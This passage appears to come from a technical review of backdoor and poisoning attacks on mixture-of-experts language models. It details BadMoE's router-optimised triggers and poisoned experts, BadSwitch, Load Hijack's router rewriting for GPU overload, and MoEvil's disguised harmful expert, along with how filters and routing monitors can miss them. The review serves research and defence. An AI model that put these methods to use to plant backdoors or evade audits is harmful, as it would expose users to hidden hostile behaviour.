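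An expert can also have low usage on one task and high usage on another. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose two OLMoE experts that had low usage on general instructions (4.5% and 9.9%) but the highest usage in their layer on dialogue summaries (72.3% and 55.5%). The backdoor still worked on 499 of 500 triggered instructions. The model's summaries scored 35.07 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 34.89 after clean fine-tuning. An auditor who looks only for experts with low usage on all tasks could therefore miss a poisoned one.

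Targeting rarely used experts matters less to the attack than its design suggests. Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on high-, median- and low-usage experts and on randomly chosen ones. On news topics in Mixtral, the busiest experts gave an ASR of 100.0% and the least-used 99.6%. The choice of expert mattered more when the goal was to make a chat model insult the user. On that task in OLMoE, low-usage experts reached 99.5%, high-usage experts 94.7% and median ones 74.7%. Usage alone is hard to accept as the explanation, because the median experts did worse than those at either extreme.

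### Finding a trigger and training the experts

Next, the attacker freezes the whole model and searches for a very short string of tokens that the router sends to the target experts. Gradients show which substitutions would raise those experts' scores, so the attacker doesn't have to try every combination. The search also favours strings to which a separate language model assigns a higher probability, which makes the trigger harder to spot in a sentence.

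Such a search can succeed because routing depends heavily on the token itself, as with indentation tokens in Mixtral. If a token goes to expert 7 in most contexts, the attacker can put it almost anywhere in a prompt and expect it to reach that expert.

The attacker has now found a way to route the trigger to two experts but has not yet poisoned them. To do that, the attacker fine-tunes the model on ordinary examples of the task mixed with a few that contain the trigger and the attacker's preferred answer. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The attacker applies it to the two target experts and the attention modules, and freezes the router and every other expert.

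The trigger still reached the target experts after this training, although a frozen router can select different experts if the attention modules' output changes. On news topics, it reached at least one target expert in all 600 test inputs for Mixtral and OLMoE, both before and after the fine-tuning. For DeepSeek-MoE, the count rose from 593 to 600.

### How well BadMoE works

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on classifying film reviews, news topics and emotions in tweets, and on two tasks where the attack changes how a chat model replies. The table shows results for three of these tasks, averaged over three training runs at a poisoning rate of 1%.

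| Model | News topics: clean accuracy | News topics: ASR | Emotions in tweets: ASR | Insulting replies: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 92.5% | 99.6% | 61.6% | 97.8% |
| OLMoE | 92.8% | 100.0% | 76.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 92.9% | 99.2% | 92.6% | 98.8% |

The tweets are the clear exception, and their results varied widely between runs. In the April 2025 version, the corresponding figures were 91.6%, 99.6% and 100.0%. The two versions differ in some details, including the Mixtral layer the attack targeted for this task, so the drop may not be due to chance alone. Still, a single successful run is evidently weak evidence that the attack is reliable.

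DeepSeek-MoE, the only one of the three models with shared experts, was no harder to attack. Its ASR was 100.0% on short film reviews and 99.9% on long ones, with clean accuracies of 97.9% and 97.0%. The attacker picks the targets from the routed experts. The shared experts still process every trigger token, but they did not override the poisoned ones.

Ordinary text hardly ever set off the backdoor. Wang and colleagues took the models backdoored to reply with an insult and ran them on 2,464 inputs without the trigger, including computer code, chat, long reports and sentences in 15 languages. Mixtral and OLMoE never produced the attacker's reply, and DeepSeek-MoE produced it once.

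The attack also worked at different depths in the network. In Mixtral, its success rate exceeded 98% on film reviews and news topics at all seven layers tested, from layer 4 to layer 28. It was best at producing insulting replies when the poisoned experts were in layers 8 to 12.

An attacker can evidently plant a backdoor without first finding a phrase that suits the router. When the researchers kept the same poisoned experts but replaced the optimised trigger with a fixed phrase, the ASR for insulting replies was 96.2% in Mixtral and 94.8% in OLMoE, only slightly lower than with the optimised trigger. Optimising the trigger makes it somewhat more reliable and, judging by later tests, harder to filter out of the input.

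Nobody knows how the attack scales beyond Mixtral, the largest model in the study. A model like Kimi K3 has far more little-used experts to choose from, but each contributes a smaller part of a layer's output. Wang and colleagues don't expect a trigger to carry over to a copy of the model that someone else has fine-tuned, since its routing may have changed.

### A small change in routing

In the chat task, as with news topics, the trigger reached a target expert in all 200 test inputs for each model. An input counts if at least one trigger token goes to at least one of the two targets, which is easy to meet in Mixtral. Given the usages above, an arbitrary token would reach one of Mixtral's targets between 22% and 42% of the time, depending on how often the router picks both together. The figure for OLMoE is at most about 2%, so its perfect score is much stronger evidence that the trigger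 itself affects the routing.

However, the trigger barely changes the average routing across the whole prompt. Wang and colleagues compared 500 prompts with and without the trigger, averaging the router's probabilities over all tokens before top-k selection. The combined probability of the two target experts rose from 24.27% to 24.77% in Mixtral, from 1.92% to 2.21% in OLMoE and from 2.49% to 2.86% in DeepSeek-MoE.

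The two findings are consistent because the trigger is a small part of the prompt. If a 40-token prompt has two trigger tokens, and the targets' combined probability rises from 2% to 8% on those two but stays at 2% on the other 38, the average rises by only 0.3 percentage points.

A probability of just 8% can be enough to put an expert in the router's top eight, since an even split among 64 experts would give each about 1.6%. Small changes in probability can therefore produce larger changes in which experts run, as the figures for the individual targets show.

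| Model | Target expert | Usage without trigger | Usage with trigger | Output size without trigger | Output size with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 5 | 19.6% | 22.8% | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| Mixtral | 7 | 22.4% | 21.0% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| OLMoE | 7 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| OLMoE | 14 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 22 | 2.8% | 3.2% | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 45 | 3.0% | 7.6% | 0.30 | 4.57 |

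Output size here is the root mean square of the numbers in an expert's output vector, averaged over the tokens for which the router selected that expert. In each model, the output of one target expert grows substantially, about twofold in Mixtral, fivefold in OLMoE and fifteenfold in DeepSeek-MoE, while the other target changes little. Mixtral's expert 7 even received slightly fewer tokens with the trigger than without it.

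In the bound, a poisoned expert can gain influence through $m$, its routing mass, or through $\Gamma$, the size of the change in its output. The influence of DeepSeek-MoE's expert 45 seems to come mostly from $\Gamma$, so a monitor that records only where tokens are routed would detect little of it.

The targets' share of the layer's total output also stays small. Averaged over the prompt, it rose from 0.5% to 4.2% in OLMoE and from 0.8% to 3.3% in DeepSeek-MoE. The effect is concentrated on a few tokens, and attention in later layers presumably carries it to where the model writes its answer. The poisoned experts are necessary for the attack, since the ASR fell to zero when the researchers restored the clean versions.

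### BadSwitch and the router override

BadSwitch (Zhao et al., NeurIPS 2025) picks its experts by their gradients during a first round of poisoned training. An expert scores highly if its average gradient on triggered examples is very different from its average gradient on clean ones, or much larger.

During the same round, the researchers learn a vector that represents a better trigger, then find the vocabulary tokens closest to it. These tokens form the trigger for the second round, which confines triggered examples to the high-scoring experts. The poisoning rate is 50%.

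The targeted group is much larger than BadMoE's pair. In every MoE layer, it contains three times as many experts as the router selects per token. For DeepSeekMoE, this is 18 experts in each of 27 layers, or 486 in all. The table shows the main results for classification.

| Model | Targets per layer | Film reviews: clean accuracy before → after | Film reviews: ASR | News topics: clean accuracy before → after | News topics: ASR |
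|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | 3 of 8 | 86.3% → 86.8% | 90.4% | 88.3% → 91.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 12 of 60 | 95.0% → 93.6% | 98.9% | 88.9% → 75.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 18 of 64 | 71.7% → 94.6% | 100.0% | 63.6% → 54.2% | 100.0% |

The attack success rates are high, but clean accuracy on news topics fell by 14 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and by 9 in DeepSeekMoE. A user might well notice these drops.

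Zhao and colleagues know which examples they poisoned, so during training they can apply a rule that confines triggered inputs to the targeted experts. The difficulty is that an ordinary router has no such rule.

In a layer with four experts and k = 2, the router might give a trigger token the scores 1, −1, 2 and 0. If the attacker has targeted experts 2 and 4, the special rule sends the token to both. Without the rule, the router picks experts 3 and 1 because they have the highest scores, and the token never reaches a targeted expert. For the backdoor to work in a downloaded model, the retraining must therefore also have changed the model so that its router sends trigger tokens to the targeted experts without the rule.

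Wang and colleagues tested BadSwitch with each model's own router selecting the experts, and its attack success rate never exceeded 15.7%. On film reviews in DeepSeek-MoE the rate was 9.3%, while Zhao and colleagues report 100.0% for the same model and task.

The missing rule may not explain the whole gap, because BadSwitch also used a much higher poisoning rate: 50%, compared with Wang and colleagues' standard 1%. One of Zhao and colleagues' own tests also suggests that the rule matters less than it seems. When they let triggered inputs use all eight experts of Switch Transformer, which amounts to normal routing, the ASR was still 87.0% and clean accuracy was 88.9%. These figures are close to the main result with three experts, which suggests that the high poisoning rate accounts for much of the success. The two teams also used different models and software. An independent test at matched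 poisoning rates would help show how much the rule matters.

One scenario that Zhao and colleagues describe avoids the problem. A company runs a review-writing assistant and secretly sells favourable reviews to its clients. It controls both the software and the model, so it could keep the special rule in place. But the company would have little need for a poisoned expert, because its software could detect the trigger and switch to a different model or prompt.

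### Load Hijack and the rewritten router

In Load Hijack, from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker rewrites the router itself so that a trigger at the start of the prompt sends nearly all the tokens that follow to a chosen set of experts. BadMoE's trigger, by contrast, mainly has to steer its own few tokens.

The router can react to a trigger that appeared many tokens earlier because the vector it scores contains information from the preceding text. Zhang and colleagues trained the router to respond to the traces that the trigger leaves in this vector.

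Rewarding the use of the target experts on triggered text also drew all the ordinary text to them, and adding the usual load-balancing loss didn't help. The researchers solved this in three steps. They first trained the router to send ordinary text away from the target experts. They then rewarded a gap between the routing mass those experts received on triggered text and on the ordinary version of the same text. Finally, they trained the router to match the clean router on ordinary text while keeping the gap. The table shows the share of Mixtral's expert assignments that went to the two target experts.

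| Router | Triggered text | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Trained on the simple objective | 100% | 100% |
| After the first step | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| After the second step | 91.8% | 33.5% |
| After the third step | 94.5% | 23.4% |

Across Mixtral, Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE and four text collections, between 92.3% and 95.6% of triggered assignments went to the target experts. On ordinary text, those experts' share stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the clean model's, so their average usage there would give almost no sign of the attack.

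The attack slows the service because a layer's experts are spread across several graphics processors (GPUs), and the layer can't finish until the busiest GPU has finished its share. Zhang and colleagues ran Mixtral on four GPUs and targeted two experts on the same GPU.

With the trigger, that GPU received an estimated 49 times as many expert assignments as each of the others. For the slowest 1% of requests, the time to the first token rose to 1.43 times its normal level. Tokens served per second fell to 0.86 times the normal level. The slowdown was far smaller than the imbalance, presumably because expert computation is only part of the work of serving a model.

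The attacker must know which experts will share a GPU. The study assumes a fixed, known layout and doesn't cover services that rearrange experts while running. The attack also worsens performance on ordinary text that contains no trigger. Mixtral's perplexity on web pages rose from 9.10 to 12.20, although its accuracy on two common benchmarks fell by only 0.4 points. Qwen1.5-MoE's accuracy on both benchmarks fell by nearly 4 points.

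Load Hijack does not plant false answers, because it leaves the experts' weights unchanged. But it suggests a stronger attack on a model's answers, in which a rewritten router would send most of a triggered prompt's tokens to poisoned experts. Neither study tested this combination, which would probably be easier to detect than BadMoE because it would change both the router's and the experts' weights and shift far more of the routing.

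### Did BadMoE poison the router?

Later papers blur this difference between the attacks. Zhang and colleagues write that BadMoE "jointly poisons dormant experts and the router", but in the revised BadMoE paper the router's weights stay frozen throughout. *Capacity Overflow* (2026), a study of backdoors in vision MoEs, groups BadMoE with BadPatches as attacks that work by "hijacking the routing behavior". That phrase is loose but defensible, since the trigger does exploit the router.

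The first version may have caused the confusion. It says the attack leaves the routing mechanism intact, but its training formula lists the "non-expert parameters" among the weights that change, and a reader could take these to include the router.

Someone who compares a suspect model with a reference checkpoint would find different changes after each attack. BadMoE would alter two experts and the attention modules but leave the router weights identical, while Load Hijack would alter only the routers.

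## What does an attacker gain by targeting a few experts instead of the whole model?

An attacker who targets a few experts has fewer weights to change. Wang and colleagues argue that this also hides the backdoor better and makes it harder to remove, but their comparisons give little support for either claim. Their BadMoE backdoor depends completely on the two experts it targets, but most of its advantage over ordinary backdoors comes from its trigger, which works about as well when the attacker trains all the experts.

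### Switching off the target experts

To test this dependence, Wang and colleagues ran 200 triggered inputs through each backdoored model. In one test they replaced the target experts' weights with the clean originals, and in another they set those experts' outputs to zero. They then did the same to an equal number of other experts. The table shows how many of the 200 inputs still produced the attacker's response.

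| Change to the model | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Target experts: clean weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target experts: outputs set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other experts: clean weights | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Other experts: outputs set to zero | 197 | 198 | 199 |

Replacing the weights is the more informative of the two tests. Setting an expert's output to zero also removes its normal function, so the attack might fail because the model is damaged. Replacing the weights with clean ones restores that function. BadMoE also changes the attention modules, and those changes stayed in place during the test, so they can't produce the attacker's response by themselves.

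BadMoE never changed the other experts' weights, so restoring the clean weights there could not have made any difference. Setting those experts' outputs to zero is the useful control, because it shows that losing a couple of experts does not stop the attack in general.

The poisoned experts are therefore necessary, but they may not contain the whole backdoor, because the attack could also need the altered attention modules. Restoring those modules while leaving the experts poisoned would show whether it does, but the published interventions only cover experts. Those interventions also disabled both targeted experts together, so they don't show whether either one could sustain the attack alone.

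### Why routing alone does not set off the backdoor

Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse, forcing the router to choose the target experts on inputs without the trigger, at as many token positions as the trigger would have occupied. They kept the number of experts per token and their total router weight the same. None of the 200 inputs produced the attacker's response in any of the three models.

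This is what we would expect if a poisoned expert responds to the content of the vector it receives. Fine-tuning on both triggered and ordinary examples would teach it to treat the two differently. As a simplified example, suppose the poisoning changes an expert's output by

$$\Delta(x) = \max(0,\ s(x) - 3)\,v$$

where $s(x)$ measures how strongly the vector $x$ carries traces of the trigger and $v$ is a direction that leads to the attacker's answer. A trigger token with $s(x) = 5$ changes the output by $2v$. An ordinary token with $s(x) = 1$ changes it by nothing. If the router gives the expert a weight of 0.5, the layer's output shifts by $v$ for the trigger token and by zero for the ordinary one, even if someone forces the ordinary token through the expert.

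In the routing-mass bound, forced routing raises $m$ but leaves $\Gamma$ small. The trigger must both reach the experts and give them a vector they respond to.

Forcing the routing at only a few positions is a fairly mild test. The OLMoE experiment is a stronger one. Its target experts ranked 55th and 35th of 64 by usage on general instructions, but first and second on dialogue summaries. Each processed more than half of the dialogue tokens without lowering the summaries' word-overlap score.

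Word overlap could miss subtle damage, and the test covered only one pair of experts in one model. Still, the result weakens the main reason for choosing rarely used experts, which is to keep ordinary text away from the poisoned weights.

### Backdoors in models without experts

Backdoors in dense models can also depend on a small part of the network. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning in dense models with about 8 billion parameters. They gave each component an on/off switch and used gradient descent to find a small set of components, called a circuit, that carries the backdoor. The circuit contained 0.42% of the model. Removing it cut the ASR from 100% to 0.4%, while the model kept over 99% of its general performance.

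Yu and colleagues tested each circuit both by removing it from the network and by running it alone. Running it alone keeps the trigger but removes the other components, whereas forced routing in BadMoE keeps the whole network but removes the trigger. A circuit can work when run alone with the trigger and still do nothing on ordinary text.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports a similar concentration in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another dense model. Each layer's attention is split into parallel units called heads, and each head weights the tokens differently. Making a single head in certain critical layers weight all tokens equally lowered the ASR by between 38.2% and 60.2%.

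BadMoE's two target experts hold about 0.75% of Mixtral's parameters, a share of the same order as the backdoor circuit in *SafeSeek*, although the two figures count different things. Ordinary training evidently concentrates backdoors without the attacker's help. BadMoE lets the attacker choose where part of the backdoor goes.

### Is it the experts or the trigger?

Backdoors with fixed triggers often succeed nearly every time. Wang and colleagues compared BadMoE with several of these backdoors, including VPI and Sleeper, which both placed a fixed phrase at the start of the input in these tests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) at a poisoning rate of 1%, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

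| Model | Task | VPI | Sleeper | BadMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Long film reviews | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 99.6 ± 0.5% | 98.3 ± 1.2% |
| Mixtral | News topics | 93.3 ± 11.7% | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 99.6 ± 0.7% |
| Mixtral | Insulting replies | 96.0 ± 0.5% | 98.7 ± 1.0% | 97.8 ± 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Long film reviews | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 58.6 ± 48.4% | 99.9 ± 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | News topics | 91.1 ± 9.2% | 82.7 ± 29.9% | 99.2 ± 0.8% |
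| DeepSeek-MoE | Insulting replies | 90.8 ± 5.0% | 86.7 ± 1.5% | 98.8 ± 0.8% |

On Mixtral, Sleeper did slightly better than BadMoE on all three tasks. On DeepSeek-MoE, BadMoE was more consistent, while Sleeper's results varied greatly between runs. Consistency would matter less to an attacker who can train several models and keep the best one, but it would still save effort.

These figures say nothing about whether concentration helps, because the fixed-trigger attacks trained the same two experts as BadMoE. Only the trigger differed.

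Another attack in the comparison, BadEdit, directly rewrites weights in every routed expert of one layer. Its ASR on news topics was 92.4% in Mixtral and 95.2% in OLMoE, but clean accuracy fell to 31.8% and 25.0%, the latter no better than guessing among the four topics. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to editing so many experts. The editing method could equally be the cause, since BadEdit did little harm to clean accuracy in DeepSeek-MoE (90.2%), where it also edited every routed expert in a layer.

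A fairer test varies the experts and the trigger separately. For the insulting-replies task, the researchers trained either all experts or only the two targeted experts, with either a fixed trigger or one optimised for routing. They then applied ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a sentence improbable under a language model.

| Model | Experts trained | Trigger | ASR without filter | Fall with filter (points) |
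|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | All | Fixed | 98.0 ± 2.7% | 60.3 |
| Mixtral | Two | Fixed | 96.2 ± 2.5% | 61.5 |
| Mixtral | All | Optimised | 96.3 ± 2.1% | 3.0 |
| Mixtral | Two | Optimised | 97.8 ± 2.3% | 1.0 |
| OLMoE | All | Fixed | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 60.0 |
| OLMoE | Two | Fixed | 94.8 ± 3.8% | 56.5 |
| OLMoE | All | Optimised | 99.8 ± 0.3% | 17.3 |
| OLMoE | Two | Optimised | 99.5 ± 0.5% | 18.5 |

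The attack's resistance to filtering comes from the optimised trigger. Switching to that trigger reduces the fall in attack success after filtering by 38 to 61 percentage points, whichever experts the attacker trains. Training two experts instead of all of them changes the fall by at most 3.5 points, and in half the cases it makes the attack more vulnerable to the filter.

BadMoE's resistance to ONION probably comes from its search favouring fluent triggers, since ONION examines only the text, not the routing. On chat prompts for Mixtral, BadMoE raised average perplexity from 260 to 329, while the BadNets trigger raised it to 772. Dropping the fluency requirement made the text much less fluent but hardly changed the attack success rate. An attacker could presumably also require fluency when choosing a trigger for a dense model.

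Optimising the trigger for routing may mainly make up for the success rate that the attacker loses by training so few experts. In OLMoE, training only two experts lowered the fixed trigger's attack success rate (ASR) from 100.0% to 94.8%, and the optimised trigger brought it back to 99.5%. The runs varied by almost as much, so the difference may not be real.

### Which experts, and how many?

Wang and colleagues repeated BadMoE with pairs of experts chosen by different rules, keeping the other settings fixed. The results had no simple relationship to how often the experts were used. If low usage were important, attacks on busy experts should work less well or cause more damage.

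| Usage of the chosen experts | Insulting replies: Mixtral | Insulting replies: OLMoE | News topics: Mixtral | News topics: OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.8 ± 2.3% | 99.5 ± 0.5% | 99.6 ± 0.7% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |
| Median | 96.2 ± 3.2% | 74.7 ± 8.4% | 97.6 ± 1.4% | 91.9 ± 4.0% |
| High | 84.5 ± 5.3% | 94.7 ± 2.1% | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 97.2 ± 4.0% |
| Random | 80.8 ± 16.8% | 95.3 ± 2.5% | 97.7 ± 1.6% | 98.4 ± 0.9% |

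Low-usage experts gave the best result in three of the four columns and came close in the fourth, so they are a sensible default for an attacker. But high-usage experts did worst only for insulting replies in Mixtral, and median-usage experts did worst in both OLMoE columns.

The standard deviations may also understate the uncertainty. If a rule such as "median usage" picks the same two experts in every run, three runs measure only how much the training varies, not how other experts with similar usage would behave. The median pair in OLMoE could just be a bad pair. Testing many pairs at each level of usage would show whether the result depends on usage or on the particular pair.

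Targeting busy experts did not make the backdoor more noticeable either. Clean accuracy on news topics stayed between 92.0% and 92.8% for every rule in both models. An automated grader scored the quality of ordinary chat replies from 1 to 10, and the averages for the four rules differed by less than 0.1 within each model.

BadSwitch seems more sensitive to which experts are chosen. When Zhao and colleagues replaced its high-scoring experts with random ones, the attack success rate on film reviews in Switch Transformer fell from 90.4% to 53.4% with one random selection and 42.0% with another. However, BadSwitch's results for the same settings differed by about 20 points between experiments, so two random selections are weak evidence.

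Poisoning more experts generally raised BadMoE's attack success rate on news topics. The effect was clearest in OLMoE, where a single poisoned expert gave the attacker less control than two or more. In Mixtral, the success rate dipped slightly when the attacker poisoned three experts. Wang and colleagues suggest that a third poisoned expert makes ordinary inputs more likely to activate a mixture of clean and poisoned experts. Mixtral also runs only two experts per token, so no trigger token can reach all three in the same layer.

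One reason to poison two experts is that the trigger might not reach one of them. In OLMoE, the trigger did not always reach the second target, expert 14, and only the first target's output grew when the trigger was present. The second expert may mostly be a backup in case the first was a poor choice, but nobody has tested this by disabling the two separately.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of targeted experts in Switch Transformer, this time per layer. With one expert, the ASR was 72.7% and clean accuracy was 55.9%, barely above guessing on a binary task. With two, the ASR was 100.0% and clean accuracy was 50.1%, and with five, they were 70.1% and 53.5%. Clean accuracy was good only with three experts or all eight. This irregular pattern looks more like unstable training than evidence for an ideal number of experts.

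### Which advantages hold up?

BadMoE trains only two of Mixtral's 256 experts, or two of OLMoE's 1,024, and the attack success rate stays about as high as when the attacker trains them all. It also trains the attention modules, so the changes aren't limited to the two experts. Training fewer weights takes less compute, but it doesn't help hide the attack. Editing even one weight changes the file's checksum, and comparing the model with a reference checkpoint identifies the two altered experts.

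There is only weak evidence that targeting a few experts makes an attack harder to notice on ordinary inputs. Mixtral's clean accuracy on news topics was 92.5% with BadMoE and between 92.3% and 92.8% with BadNets, VPI and Sleeper, all of which trained the same experts. The comparison between training all experts and training only two would be a better test, but its published results cover only attack success.

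The claim that targeting a few experts makes a backdoor more persistent is the hardest to judge. After further fine-tuning of Mixtral on clean data, BadMoE's attack success rate (ASR) for insulting replies fell only from 100.0% to 98.5%. BadNets fell from 97.5% to 90.0%, Sleeper from 99.0% to 86.5% and VPI from 96.5% to 76.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that BadMoE survives because its experts receive few clean tokens, and therefore few corrections. This can't explain the gap if the other backdoors are in the same experts. The explanation also fits Mixtral poorly, because the two targeted experts receive nearly as many tokens as the average expert. These results come from a single training run of each attack.

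The explanation is more plausible for a model with many experts. OLMoE's expert 14 receives so few ordinary tokens that clean fine-tuning might barely change it, though every token would still update the altered attention modules. To test this, researchers could plant the same backdoor and trigger in all experts of one model and in two experts of another, then fine-tune both on the same clean data.

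## What happens when the poisoned expert is supplied by an outsider?

A developer who builds an MoE from other people's models gives each contributor complete control over one expert. A contributor only has to hand over a poisoned model, while BadMoE's attacker needs the finished MoE to pick experts and search for a trigger. *MOEVIL* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2025) showed that one poisoned model out of four can make the assembled MoE answer most harmful requests. The poisoned model also answers nearly all of those requests when used alone, so a basic safety test before assembly would expose it.

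### Building an MoE from separate models

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) gave a widely copied recipe for combining separately trained models into an MoE. They trained three copies of Llama-2 7B, a dense model from Meta, one each on mathematics, computer code and Wikipedia. They then used the feed-forward networks of these three specialists and the original model as the four experts in each layer of the MoE. They averaged the four models' attention weights, added a new router to each layer, and trained the whole model on data from all the domains for another 80 billion tokens.

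Retraining the experts in that last stage turned out to be unnecessary. In a shorter test, the average score on five benchmarks was 34.6 when Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained everything and 34.7 when they froze the experts. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) train only the router after assembly, using 5% of the fine-tuning data. These shortcuts save a lot of computing power, but they leave each expert's weights as the contributor delivered them.

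One team trained all the specialists in both of those projects. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* for organisations that cannot share their data, such as hospitals and banks. Each data owner downloads the same public model and turns it into a small MoE with two experts, both copies of the public model's feed-forward layers. The owner freezes one copy and the attention layers, and trains the other copy on private data. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen expert, the trained experts can be combined without joint training.

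The owner also trains a piece of the router. The router's matrix has one row $r_i$ for each expert, and the expert's score for a token is

$$h_i = r_i \cdot x + b_i$$

where $b_i$ is a negative constant that stops private experts from winning too many tokens from the public one. Each owner trains its own row, and the organiser stacks the rows to form the full router. The organiser can then tune the router on public text that resembles the private data, but doesn't have to.

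The largest FlexOlmo model has eight experts, four of which process each token. Its average benchmark score was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Shi and colleagues simulated the private datasets, so these results don't show how the method works with real outside parties, honest or not.

### What one contributor controls

Unlike ordinary MoE training, FlexOlmo ties each dataset to one expert, so the news dataset trains only the news expert. This design makes $c$ equal to 1 in the dilution formula, and the only clean tokens diluting the poison are the contributor's own. A malicious contributor can therefore choose any poisoned share.

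The design also helps an attacker who can only slip documents into an honest contributor's collection. The smallest private dataset, taken from Reddit, has 9.9 billion tokens, out of about 3,000 billion across all the datasets. The 420,000 poisoned tokens that were enough for Souly and colleagues would make up 0.004% of the Reddit data but only 0.000014% of the total. Their experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than the share, so the higher share may not help much. The attacker probably gains more from knowing in advance which expert will learn the poison. Nobody appears to have tested such an attack on FlexOlmo.

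The organiser receives the expert's weights but not its training data, and can learn little about the data from the weights. Shi and colleagues tried to recover documents from the mathematics dataset by giving a model the first 32 tokens of each one. They recovered 1.6% of the documents from a standalone mathematics model and 0.7% from FlexOlmo. These low rates are good for privacy, but they also mean that an organiser is unlikely to find poisoned documents this way, especially without knowing how they begin.

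A contributor who supplies a router row also influences the routing. Suppose an honest row would give a token a score of 0.5, and the other experts score about 1. Tripling every number in the row, with the constant $b_i$ at zero, raises the score to 1.5, so the router sends the token to the contributor's expert. An organiser can check for unusually large rows or retrain the router on public data. There seems to be no published attack of this kind.

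FlexOlmo freezes attention, which confines the damage to the contributed expert and its router row. Morrison and colleagues found that freezing attention made experts much worse at learning in the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Their method lets each specialist change the shared layers in those stages and then averages the results. If outsiders supplied the specialists, a malicious contributor could alter weights that process every token, though averaging over several models would weaken the change.

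### MoEvil's two obstacles

Kim and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model that is good at mathematics. A company downloads it and uses its feed-forward layers as one expert in an MoE. The attacker expects this use but doesn't know the router's design and has no access to the assembly process. Their attack, MoEvil, aims to make the MoE comply with harmful requests whenever anyone makes them. It isn't a backdoor, because it has no trigger.

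The researchers fine-tuned four copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each for mathematics, code, commonsense reasoning and biomedical questions, and poisoned only the mathematics copy. They then assembled the mixture as an unsuspecting company would, freezing the experts, using top-2 routing and training the router on 1,000 examples from each speciality and 1,000 general instructions.

The first obstacle is dilution, because the layer adds the poisoned expert's output to a safe expert's. Suppose the safe expert pushes the model towards refusing with a strength of 2, and the poisoned expert pushes towards complying with a strength of 1. If the router gives each a weight of 0.5, the net push is 0.5 towards refusing. At these weights, the poisoned expert needs a strength of more than 2 to make the net push favour complying. Kim and colleagues strengthened its push with preference training,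 which makes harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely.

The other obstacle is that the attacker can't modify the router. It is trained on mathematics, code and other ordinary tasks, so its training doesn't teach it to send harmful requests to the mathematics expert. But the router only scores vectors, which the attacker can influence. Kim and colleagues trained the mathematics model so that its internal vectors at the start of a harmful answer resemble those in its solutions to mathematics problems. A router that has learned to recognise mathematics then tends to pick the poisoned expert for harmful answers too.

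The opening words of a response matter most because a model that has started to comply usually continues. In 11 of the Llama mixture's 28 layers, the poisoned expert's average router weight over those words was above 0.33, compared with 0.25 for an even split among four experts. The disguise presumably still works after the experts are combined because the poisoned expert's outputs in earlier layers help form the vectors that later routers score.

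The table compares MoEvil with two simpler ways to poison the same expert. Harmfulness is the percentage of 520 harmful requests for which Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled the mixture's answer harmful. Capability is the mixture's average score on the four specialities, as a percentage of what the unpoisoned specialists scored.

| Poisoning of the mathematics expert | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: capability | Qwen: harmfulness | Qwen: capability |
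|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 95.66 | 2.50 | 97.71 |
| Preference training | 0.77 | 96.05 | 6.15 | 95.25 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 51.92 | 95.33 | 35.19 | 96.23 |
| MoEvil | 79.42 | 96.41 | 64.04 | 95.15 |

In the Llama mixture, MoEvil raised the number of harmful answers from 3 to 413. A company that tested only the mixture's skills would have no reason to suspect anything. The one notable drop in skill was in the Qwen mixture's coding score, from 70.12 to 63.41, and the two simpler poisonings also lowered that score.

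MoEvil's two parts seem to depend on each other, since most of the gain came from combining them. In the Llama mixture, preference training alone had almost no effect. Without preference training, MoEvil scored 55.19, only slightly more than the 51.92 from fine-tuning on harmful answers, which uses much the same training but omits the disguise.

### How much depends on the rest of the mixture?

Adding safe experts reduces harmfulness, but slowly. With six experts instead of four, the Llama mixture's harmfulness was still 54.62. The router's design also affects harmfulness, but not consistently.

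| Router | Llama: harmfulness | Qwen: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 79.42 | 64.04 |
| Top-2 without the load-balancing loss | 65.00 | 56.54 |
| One expert sampled per token | 32.88 | 85.77 |
| All experts run, with different weights | 64.04 | 76.92 |

Sampling one expert per token gave the lowest figure for Llama and the highest for Qwen, so a developer can't rely on it as a defence.

The simpler poisonings were even less predictable. Preference training scored 0.77 in the full Llama mixture but 58.46 in one without the code expert. For fine-tuning on harmful answers, removing the code expert instead lowered the score from 51.92 to 3.65. Kim and colleagues found that the router often selected the safe code expert over one poisoned by preference training. A simple attack that fails in one mixture may therefore succeed after a developer replaces one safe expert.

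The poisoned expert's speciality made the largest difference. MoEvil reached 90.38 with the code expert, but only 15.38 with the reasoning expert and 4.62 with the biomedical one. The last two were trained on datasets with single-letter answers, which look nothing like a long harmful explanation. The answer format probably matters more here than the medical subject, and a biomedical expert trained on full explanations might be as useful to an attacker as the mathematics one.

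### Safety training and defensive experts

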